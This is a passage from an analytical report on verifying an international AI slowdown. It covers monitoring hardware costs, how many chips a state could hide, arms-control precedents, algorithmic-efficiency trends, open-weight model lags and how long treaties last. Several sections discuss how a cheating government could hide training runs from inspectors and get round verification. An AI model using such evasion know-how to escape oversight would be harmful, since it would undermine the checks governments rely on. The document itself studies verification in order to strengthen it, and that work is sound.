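Outside the buildings, a halt is harder to check, because a run on about 80 H100s could exceed MIRI's cap within a year. MIRI set the cap low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, so one run over it probably wouldn't be a disaster. But to enforce the cap strictly, inspectors would have to find very small stocks of chips that Plan A's inspectors could ignore.

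The cost of equipment is unlikely to make either proposal fail. Kokotajlo expects Plan A's initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the building and its equipment, and that taps inside it would cost about 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million for the outside taps and about $20–150 million for the inside ones.

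Time is a bigger problem. Alexander reports that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, but the plan's initial stop would last only about six months. Governments would therefore have to start building the equipment before they signed, or rely mainly on human inspectors at first.

### How many chips could stay hidden

Supporters of Plan A quote several figures for the chips that would escape inspection. The figures look inconsistent mainly because they measure different things. The table converts them into H100-equivalents, assuming the scenario's world total of 200 million at the start of 2029.

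| Share of the world's AI compute | What it measures | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | Compute outside large data centres | 2 million |
| 1.5% | Existing chips that a census might miss | 3 million |
| 0.1–1.4% | What China might divert before a deal (80% interval) | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| 0.75% | The median estimate of that diversion | 1.5 million |
| 0.25% | The secret project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 |

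The 1% that Kokotajlo places outside large data centres is mostly in laptops and small companies' servers, whose owners have nothing to do with a secret project.

The estimates of cheating come from the AI Futures Project's study of covert projects, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The study assumes that China starts a competent diversion effort a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Alexander's 1.5% is just above that range, so it looks like a cautious upper limit.

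According to a reply to the reader, the median of 1.5 million is the figure "before accounting for detection". That number presumably covers chips that go missing at the start and does not include the chance that someone discovers the project once it is running. The AI Futures Project says that many people on its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

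These percentages can also be misleading because they are shares of the whole world's compute. Forethought puts China's share before the deal at about 8%, which would be 16 million of the 200 million. A secret stock of 1.5 million would equal about 9% of China's share. The project's median estimate therefore doesn't support Alexander's claim that the United States could be confident of seeing at least 98.5% of China's chips.

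Plan A depends most on how the secret project compares with the open ones. A commenter writing on the team's behalf in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* estimates that the secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. By Kokotajlo's rule that ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast, its research would go about a fifth as fast as theirs did. The secret project would also struggle to use the expert-level AIs that the deal allows, because inspectors would monitor their work.

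The same comment estimates about a 10% chance that a secret project will match the best human experts before 2040 without being detected, and about a 50% chance that the deal will collapse or seriously weaken by then. If these estimates are roughly right, supporters of Plan A have more reason to worry about politics than about hidden chips.

Someone who thinks a small hidden project could quickly build superintelligence might conclude that a deal is too dangerous. Kokotajlo replies that if 100,000 chips in a basement would be enough, the leading companies could build it much sooner with their far larger data centres, so the present race is even more frightening. This is a good answer to anyone who treats covert projects as a reason to keep racing, but those projects would still be just as hard to find.

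A hidden project would be a bigger threat to a halt, because the open projects wouldn't stay ahead of it. With 500,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of full speed, it could do a training run 350 times MIRI's cap in about 20 days. Better methods would make the same chips more dangerous over time.

### What arms inspectors could see

Earlier treaties suggest which of these checks are likely to work. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors confirmed the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles, and each country kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. AI data centres, like missiles and missile factories, are large and countable.

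Undeclared sites have been harder to monitor. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, regularly inspected the sites that Iraq had declared. Iraq was secretly working on a bomb, and inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then sought wider rights to visit sites that governments hadn't declared.

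The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons, and a tiny sample of germs can grow into a large stock. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but much of what they knew came from a senior scientist who defected in 1989. Whistleblowers can therefore take a long time to appear, although Soviet scientists had no safe way to report.

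On this comparison, the parts of both proposals that deal with large data centres look fairly promising, because counting chips is more like counting missiles. MIRI's research ban looks much less promising, because policing AI research is more like policing biology.

### Secrets and ideas

Inspectors can also be spies. A developer's models and training data pass through the machines that the other side would want to monitor.

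Engineers hope to verify an agreement without exposing confidential data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that keeps such data in the monitored facility and gives the other side only what both agreed in advance to disclose. Engineers could in principle build the system from parts already on sale and add it to existing hardware. Guards and inspectors would have to make sure that technicians had wired the devices correctly, but they wouldn't need to examine the inside of every chip. Amodo, which develops such tools, proposes a similar arrangement in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, in which outsiders could check a short list of claims but never see the model's parameters or the customers' data.

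Security can still get in the way of inspection, because encryption that protects a developer's network traffic from thieves may also make it harder for an inspector to read. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants in a workshop on these devices found a possible conflict over encrypted traffic with one of the strictest security standards for AI developers, and discussed ways around it.

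Plan A would avoid much of the difficulty by requiring developers to publish their research, since inspectors can't steal what is already public. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a developer could misbehave as soon as the auditors left, or persuade them that dangerous training was harmless safety research. If the data centres' research logs appeared online in real time, experts at rival companies and in other governments could spot the problem at once. But Washington would have to give up far more secrets than it would expect to lose through inspections, and anyone running a covert project could read the logs too.

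Even so, ideas are harder to inspect than machines, because researchers need no chips to think of an idea and few to test a small one. MIRI would rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its proposed research ban. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted Chinese officials and researchers to work permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another warned that if someone found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn of it and each could use it in secret.

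METR's review of Anthropic suggests that inspectors could learn a good deal about a company's research if the company cooperated. But because of Anthropic's redactions, the public had to trust METR on much of what it reported. The Chinese government would probably not trust an American inspector that way, so it would need its own inspectors or evidence it could check itself.

### After the alarm

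Inspectors would raise many false alarms. Suppose they carry out 1,200 inspections a year, 1% of inspections of honest sites raise a false alarm, and one site is cheating. They would expect about 12 false alarms a year. Even if they had a 90% chance of catching the cheat, any given alarm would have only about a 7% chance of being real. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also raised an alarm, that chance would rise to about 87%.

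The two governments would therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm before making an accusation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every technical fault as deliberate cheating, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger. It proposes that the parties test the system to learn what usually causes false alarms, then agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, to follow until they can tell an error from a violation. Baker and colleagues add that the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation.

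Plan A is vague about this stage. One critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario sees few options between complaining about a breach and destroying the other side's data centres, and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". More detailed procedures would help, but they can't make a government act. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, and the two argued for five years until the treaty ended. In some of the failures that Plan A describes, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies or leaders approve a system that they badly want to be safe.

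Verification is useful even when no one can be sure of punishing a violation, because a government that learns of one early can at least stop holding back before its rival gains much of a lead.

### What engineers can test now

Engineers can test much of the equipment before any government agrees to a treaty. Cankaya reports that engineers could build small but fairly realistic demonstrations of network taps from standard parts, and that workshop participants were still deciding on their plans. In a discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one contributor recommends checking inference (the running of finished models) first, and auditing new models after training until methods for checking the training itself are ready. The same discussion links to June 2026 work on algorithms for checking both inference and training.

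Inference is a good place to start verification because it should be repeatable. If an operator freezes a model and its software, an inspector who enters the same text should get exactly the same answer. The input for a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) is only about two megabytes. One researcher estimates that a large training run would use at least a million times the permitted data or computation, so inspectors could notice it without a very precise measurement.

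Outsiders already use satellite images to check what companies say about their large data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with the companies' announcements and finds discrepancies. Satellite images can help inspectors check declarations in the same way, but they don't show what the chips inside a building are computing.

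Amodo is building tools to check claims such as "this training run is using the agreed code and data". It wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. If governments wait for finished tools before discussing the terms of an agreement, engineers may build tools that check the wrong claims.

The work published in 2026 suggests that the parts of a verification system are affordable and fairly practical, but it provides much less evidence that the whole system would withstand a government determined to cheat. The US and Chinese governments could test this by setting up a small data centre that held no secrets. One country's engineers would try to hide forbidden training among permitted jobs, the other's inspectors would try to find it, and then the two countries would swap roles. After enough rounds, both governments would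 know how often the inspectors caught cheating and how often they accused an honest operator.

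## How fast AI know-how spreads

Finding 98% of the world's AI chips is enough for inspectors only as long as nobody can build dangerous AI with the other 2%. Algorithmic progress shortens that period because better methods need less compute to reach a given ability. Methods also spread through papers, code and downloadable models, which are much harder to stop at a border than chips.

A treaty that only capped the size of training runs would therefore not stop AI from advancing, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, that governments would then have to lower the cap and then monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Controlling chips would stop working, at the latest, once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The dispute is about how many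 years that would take.

### How fast the requirement falls

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model relating performance to compute and date, using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites this work when it states that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year.

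Anson Ho, the study's lead author, now trusts it less. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he explains that it wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. But Ho's own best guess has gone up. Including post-training, when developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, he thinks efficiency improves about tenfold a year, which means a halving time of less than four months. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and he says his guess might change from day to day.

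An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests the opposite. Patel and Han took a published model design and a public set of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them mostly with multiple-choice questions. Design and data together made training only 1.57 times as efficient each year, which halves the computing needed about every 18 months. Data contributed more than three times as much as design. But the experiment left out AI-written training text. It also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, even though this method has driven much of the recent progress.

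*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates, giving most weight to the compute needed to run a model rather than to train one. It found a halving time of about nine months, with a range of 4 to 20 months.

All these figures describe the past. If Cotra is right that methods at Anthropic are now improving two to three times as fast as before, a halving time of eight months has shrunk to three or four months at that company.

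### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) contains the finding most helpful to people who think the race can be stopped. The researchers wanted to know which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They replaced components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, all the improvements they tested produced less than a tenfold gain.

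They then trained models of different sizes and found that one invention helped large models much more than small ones. This was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to a typical training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and multiplied the gains:

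352 (transformer) × 3.7 (better balance between model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total if every doubling counts equally. A commenter on Plan A gave a similar figure, 90%, without a source.

If this is right, much of what looked like new discoveries after 2017 was developers getting more out of the transformer by training larger models. A cap on compute would end those gains. The other two gains combine to about tenfold over six years, which implies a halving time of about 22 months. New discoveries might also become rarer, because a method that works best at large scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

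But the small runs in this study are very small. The researchers estimate that methods improved only about twentyfold over the decade for runs of 10^16 operations, which one H100 can perform in about ten seconds. The 3,400-fold gain applies to runs of about 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s can complete in a few weeks. A government with hundreds of thousands of hidden chips could do much larger runs and would get the full benefit of the improved methods. The finding is therefore much more reassuring about hobbyists than about a state that cheats.

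It also depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the researchers had to extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude to reach the largest scales. The study stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on data or reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured algorithmic progress differently, but its data covered too narrow a range of training compute to test whether the gains depend on scale.

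The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that most progress at the frontier came from compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold there, while methods shared across the industry made models only 7.5 times as efficient. That supports the view that the frontier would slow down without more chips. But the paper also finds that better techniques matter most below the frontier, where a hidden project would be working. Patel and Han measured slow progress in small models, as scale dependence predicts, but they suspect that careful data selection helps small models most. Ho adds that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

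Scale dependence is probably real for the transformer. Whether it also applies to the data and reinforcement learning behind recent progress is still unclear.

### How far behind the followers are

New methods would matter less if only the leading companies could use them. One sign of how fast they spread is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot AI, released it on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The true lag is probably longer,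 since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, one of the abilities that worry governments most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. A few months earlier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models had made in April.

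The measured lag also depends on the test. According to *How far behind are open models?* (2026), open models trail by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen, so the public tests probably overstate how far open models have caught up.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the gap between the two countries' best models "has closed almost completely". Both can be true, because a lag of several months may amount to only a few points on a test. Predictions about the gap have also proved unreliable. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the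 most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important general tests.

So within a year of a stop, many others will probably be able to do whatever the leaders could do on the day it began, unless the agreement also forbids developers to release their models. They won't need a large data centre. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A stop that came after someone had trained a dangerous model would therefore have to control far more chips than one that came before.

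### Do followers need someone to follow?

These lags come from a race in which the leaders keep moving, so they don't show how fast the followers would advance alone. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 separates two questions that people often confuse: how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is now.

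If the leader has sped up, a follower four months behind may need more than four months to reach the leader's current level. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models four months behind on average, or 8 points on its index of AI capabilities. At 15 points a year, the pace that the AI Futures Project gave for the leaders in August, a follower would need more than six months to gain those 8 points. It would need even longer if it learned more slowly without new models to study.

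Followers learn from leaders partly through distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, which can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities with about 3% of the compute used to train that model. The investment firm Sequoia Capital writes in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that every Western advance "creates another teacher for Chinese labs".

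Distillation is only part of the explanation. Sequoia Capital also credits China's researchers, chips and strong base models. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, distillation from American models contributed at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3's success. The Chinese companies also manage with much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as China's Minimax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

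Some know-how stays inside companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same ability, and suggests that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

An American stop would therefore slow China's developers without stopping them. A joint stop would bind the most capable followers along with the leaders, so developers outside it would have no new frontier models from either country to copy. Short lags are strong evidence against one country stopping alone, but much weaker evidence of how quickly anyone outside a joint agreement could go beyond the point where the leaders stopped.

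### How long a margin lasts

Suppose that a dangerous training run needs an amount of compute C today, and that a hidden stock of chips can supply a smaller amount, c. If the requirement halves every h months, then after t months it is

C × 2^(−t ÷ h)

The hidden stock becomes sufficient when this has fallen to c, so the margin lasts

T = h × log₂(C ÷ c)

If the run needs 200 times what the hidden stock can supply, the requirement has to halve about 7.6 times before the stock is enough. The table shows how long that takes at the speeds measured so far and at a slower one.

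| Source of the halving time | Halving time | How long a 200-fold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's latest guess, in Epoch AI | 3.6 months | 2.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 8 months | 5 years |
| Tadepalli | 9 months | 6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, whole period | 11 months | 7 years |
| Patel and Han | 18 months | 12 years |
| Illustration | 24 months | 15 years |

Slowing research lengthens the margin much more than finding extra chips does. If the halving time is eight months, inspectors who cut the hidden stock to a tenth would gain about two years. Lengthening the halving time to 24 months would gain ten years. Gaining ten years through inspections alone would require raising the ratio from 200 to 8 million.

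The decline may be less smooth than the formula suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone improved efficiency by a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023, so another invention of that size would wipe out a 200-fold margin at once. C is also unknown. A cheat could lower it by starting from a powerful open-weight model instead of from scratch, and could raise c by running the hidden chips for longer. But the formula also assumes that the hidden project gets every improvement as soon as anyone finds it, which is too pessimistic if the agreement keeps new methods secret.

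Plan A is more optimistic than a halving time of eight months would allow. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports its estimate that a country hiding 1.5% of its own compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion. Suppose that getting there at the start of the deal would take all the chips then used for AI research, and that these are half of the world's total. If China has 8% of the world's chips and hides 1.5% of them, a halving time of eight months gives a margin of nearly six years. If it instead hides 1.5% of the whole world's chips, about a thirty-third of what the project needed at the start, the margin falls to less than three and a half years. A ten-year margin would then require a halving time of about 24 months. For the smaller secret project in the plan's own scenario, which has 0.25% of the world's chips, a ten-year margin would require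 a halving time of about 16 months.

The project's own model is more detailed than this formula and includes reasons to expect slower progress. A secret team with few chips would make few discoveries of its own. Plan A would also steer the open companies towards improving their models with more compute rather than better methods, so less of their progress would help a cheat. The estimate of a decade therefore depends on how well the plan slows algorithmic progress, as well as on the size of the hidden stock. It also assumes that nobody finds a radically cheaper way to build AI. Alexander accepts that the time is limited in any case. He thinks no agreement between rivals who distrust each other can work once the kind of hardware found in universities can train dangerous AI.

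### Would a stop slow research itself?

The halving times in the table come from years in which companies were rapidly adding researchers and chips. Tadepalli uses a growth rate of about 2.4-fold a year for research staff, and calculates that each time the total research done to date doubled, efficiency roughly doubled too. Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress has required more and more effort.

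These figures give a rough estimate of how progress would slow if research effort stopped growing. Effort has grown so fast that all past research amounts to only about 14 months of work at the present rate. If that rate stayed constant, the next doubling of efficiency would take 14 months, the one after it 28, and the third 56. Each doubling would take longer still if companies moved researchers to other work because they could no longer sell more capable models. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a cap on training runs would slow research further by preventing large experiments.

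That estimate assumes that people do the research. Tadepalli also asks whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI progress with no additional chips or staff, and in 49% of his simulations they do. He warns that this figure is not the probability that it will happen. His model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training, which a stop would restrict. The result depends more on the speed of efficiency gains than on all his other inputs combined. AI systems never sustain the acceleration when he assumes the slowest fifth of plausible speeds, but they do 85% of the time with the fastest fifth. Fast algorithmic progress would thus weaken a stop both by shrinking the margin and by making it more likely that AI could speed up the research that shrinks it.

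A halt would therefore be much easier to maintain if it began before AI could do most AI research. Barnett reaches the same conclusion, arguing that rules restricting human researchers would do little to restrain automated ones.

Governments could also limit what researchers study and publish. Barnett thinks a stop lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions of this kind. He classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas finding chips that have already spread would only be difficult. A government can tighten a chip limit that turns out to be too loose, but it can't make people forget a published method.

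### Plan A's open research

Plan A would make almost all AI research public. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan's "total research transparency" as a rule that everyone can see anything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. Anyone could also run any experiment that a company researcher could run. A hidden project could therefore learn better methods without spies, and the relevant halving time would be that of the whole world's research.

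The plan's supporters have two answers. First, a company that must publish its discoveries can't profit from keeping them secret, so it has less reason to look for them. This is plausible but far from certain, because Google's researchers published the transformer freely in 2017 and companies still compete to be first. Second, some know-how is hard to use even after publication. Methods that are useful only on enormous numbers of chips, and software built for one kind of hardware, would help a small secret project less than an open one.

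The second answer relies on scale dependence, so Plan A depends on a stronger version of Gundlach and colleagues' finding than a halt does. Under a halt, the finding would mean that a cap on compute slows research. But compute keeps growing under Plan A and the results are public, so the finding would have to mean that the new methods give little help to a project with 500,000 chips. Their experiments can't establish that, because they used models far smaller than such a project could train.

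## How fast politics changes and how long agreements last

A technical margin of five or ten years is useful only if governments sign an agreement soon and keep it for that long. People disagree about whether governments will do either, and their forecasts often come from a general view of politics they held long before they thought about AI.

### Slow politics and sudden politics

On one view, politics is slow because it follows interests. Companies, armed forces, ministries and voters all have interests in how things are, many can block a change, and their interests shift little from year to year. The best forecast of what a government will accept in 2029 is therefore what it accepts now. Dave Friedman reasons in roughly this way when he accuses Plan A of relying on an "awakening" theory of politics, in which leaders change course once they see what is at stake. He objects that a scenario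 meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political transformation the policy needs. Forecasts that assume slow politics do well in ordinary years, because most predicted upheavals don't happen.

The other view is that politics looks stable until a shock and then changes very fast. The economist Timur Kuran explained how this can happen in *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article about the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. People often hide what they want when saying it would harm them, which he calls preference falsification. Each person has a threshold, which is how much open support there must be before they will join in.

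In a group of ten senior officials, a small change in one person's attitude could raise open support for a slowdown from 10% to 90%. Suppose one official will call for a slowdown whatever the others do, two will speak once two colleagues have, and the remaining seven are waiting for three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten. The first official speaks and nobody follows. But if one of the two who were waiting for two colleagues becomes slightly bolder and needs only one, she speaks second. The other official who was waiting for two then speaks, followed by the one waiting for three, and so on until nine of the ten have spoken.

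If Kuran is right, a government's refusal today is weak evidence of what it will refuse after a shock. But his account gives supporters of a deal only limited reason for hope. People's thresholds are hidden, so nobody can tell in advance whether one more person speaking out would start a cascade or whether the group is nowhere near one. An agreement would also need a change of mind in both Washington and Beijing at about the same time, and speaking out first is far riskier in Beijing.

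Kuran explains why opinion can move suddenly. Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, wrote in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas already available. Scott Alexander cites this argument on Astral Codex Ten as a reason for publishing Plan A before anyone in power wants it.

A crisis can also intensify a race. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, frightened Americans raced harder. By contrast, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the two governments had set up a hotline and signed a partial test ban. An AI disaster that Washington blamed on Beijing might well make the United States race harder. Plans B, C and D would also be available to governments in a crisis.

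The two views are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied decades of American policy and found long periods of very small changes interrupted by a few very large ones. People who accept this pattern can still disagree about whether a large change will come before superintelligence does, and about which direction it will take.

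### The spring of 2020

People who think politics can change suddenly often cite the pandemic. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a commentator who compares today's dismissals of the plan to opinions in January 2020 about whether Trump would introduce the Covid unemployment benefits. The article adds that closing all "non-essential" activity and handing out trillions in cash seemed a crazy violation of liberty until the alternative was worse.

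American policy changed quickly when Covid-19 arrived. The United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case in late January 2020. By the end of March, Congress had passed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, which gave unemployed people an extra $600 a week. The Senate approved it by 96 votes to 0. By early April, about 40 states had told their residents to stay at home. In January, a forecaster who considered the Republican Senate and a president seeking re-election on a strong economy would have put the chance of all this close to zero.

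But most states lifted their orders within about three months, and the extra $600 ended in July. Voters could also see the death toll rising every day, while there might be no such sign if developers were losing control of an AI.

The international record is much less encouraging. In 2020 the American and Chinese governments blamed each other for the outbreak, and the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization. The organisation's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, and the United States took no part. The pandemic is therefore good evidence that a frightened government can impose extraordinary limits at home within weeks, but if anything it suggests that frightened rivals will be slow to agree. It gives more reason to hope for an emergency American pause on AI than for a treaty.

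### Which past cases to count

Estimates of the chance that the United States and China will sign a binding limit on AI within five years depend heavily on which past cases the forecaster counts.

American and Soviet or Russian leaders signed new limits on their nuclear forces in seven of the 77 years since the first Soviet bomb test: 1972, 1979, 1987, 1991, 1993, 2002 and 2010. That rate implies about a 9% chance of a new agreement in any one year, or 38% over five years. The United States and China have never signed a binding bilateral agreement to limit a weapon in 47 years of diplomatic relations. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the odds of something that has never happened, gives about a 2% chance that they will do so in the next year and 9% in the next five. Both calculations are crude and neither uses any facts about AI, but the estimate based on the American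 and Soviet record is about four times higher.

Two of the seven arms control agreements, SALT II and START II, never took legal effect. Just Security's *Arms Control After New START* points out that long stretches of the Cold War passed without a ratified treaty on strategic weapons in force, though both sides largely observed SALT II's limits until 1986. A pessimist can add that the first limits on nuclear forces came 23 years after the nuclear race began. The same delay after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would put the first limit on AI in 2045.

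The nearest thing to a precedent for an AI agreement with China is the 2024 US-Chinese statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* suggests that worry about AI may have slightly weakened Beijing's long reluctance to discuss its nuclear posture. It also says that only dire mistrust could have made such a common-sense statement necessary. The two countries' record on measurable promises is mixed at best. Under the trade deal of January 2020, China bought less than 60% of the American exports it had promised to buy.

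Bans on profitable technologies are a third possible comparison, with mixed results. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led to the near-total elimination of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though they were profitable. Governments have made far less progress on fossil fuels. Finke reports that only 57 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had submitted their latest climate plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline, and the United States has withdrawn from the agreement twice. Nobody can estimate odds from these cases, because there is no list of all the profitable technologies that governments might have banned but didn't.

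AI fits none of these classes well. Nuclear warheads earn no revenue, so no shareholders lost money when governments capped them. CFCs had no military value, and manufacturers soon had substitutes to sell. Most American agreements with China have concerned trade, climate or routine contacts, where neither side feared for its survival. Frontier AI is profitable, has military value and may endanger its owner, a combination no earlier agreement had to handle.

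People who expect cooperation and people who expect betrayal can both cite history endlessly without persuading each other, so one reader in the online discussion of Plan A suggested that they ask under what conditions each has happened, and which of those conditions hold now. The first limits on missiles came once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in numbers and satellites could count the launchers. The CFC ban came when the industry could see a way to replace its product. For AI, inspectors could probably count large data centres, the two governments may each think they will win, and existing models are only a partial substitute for better ones. This approach replaces a quarrel about history with smaller questions that people can investigate, though it won't yield a precise probability.

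### How long deals last

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and worked well for years. According to the Quincy Institute, both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, and inspectors made 18 visits a year while relations worsened. Russia stopped following the inspection rules in early 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the United States followed. The Deep Cuts Commission's *After New START* explains that both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits while the treaty remained in force.

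New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump had declined President Putin's offer to respect its central limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). His administration wanted China in any new agreement, and RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) notes that China's arsenal had more than doubled in five years, to about 600 warheads. Better inspection technology would not have solved either problem. An AI deal between two countries could also fail because of a war elsewhere or because a third country had grown too strong to leave out.

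The Iran nuclear deal lasted a much shorter time. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. Trump pulled the United States out in May 2018, promising a better deal, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. In Truthdig's *Trump on START Nuke Treaty*, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities points out that almost eight years later there was no new agreement and Iran was closer to a bomb.

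The main arms treaties between the United States and Moscow give a rough failure rate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, lasted 30 years before the United States withdrew in 2002. The INF Treaty lasted 26 years before the United States accused Russia of breaking it, START I lasted its planned 15 years, and New START lasted 12 before Russia suspended it. That is three breakdowns in a combined 83 years, or 3.6% a year, which implies about a 30% chance of failure within ten years. Including the Iran deal raises this to just under 40%. The 30% estimate rests on only three breakdowns, so its standard 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%, which is compatible with almost any reasonable view.

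Plan A's authors are somewhat more pessimistic than this average. They put the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at the 48% that Friedman cites, which *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the co-authors, rounds to about 50%. If the risk were the same every year, it would be:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − 0.48)^(1/10) ≈ 6.3%

The risk probably isn't the same every year. Another author wrote in the online discussion that he puts it at 35–40% within the first five years, divided about equally between collapse and serious impairment. Combined with the ten-year figure, this implies a risk of 8–10% a year in the first five years and 3–4% a year afterwards. The table shows the chance that a deal is still in good order under each assumption. The figures beyond ten years assume the same rates continue.

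| Years after signing | Same risk every year | Higher risk in the first five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 63% |
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 20 | 27% | 36% |
| 30 | 14% | 25% |

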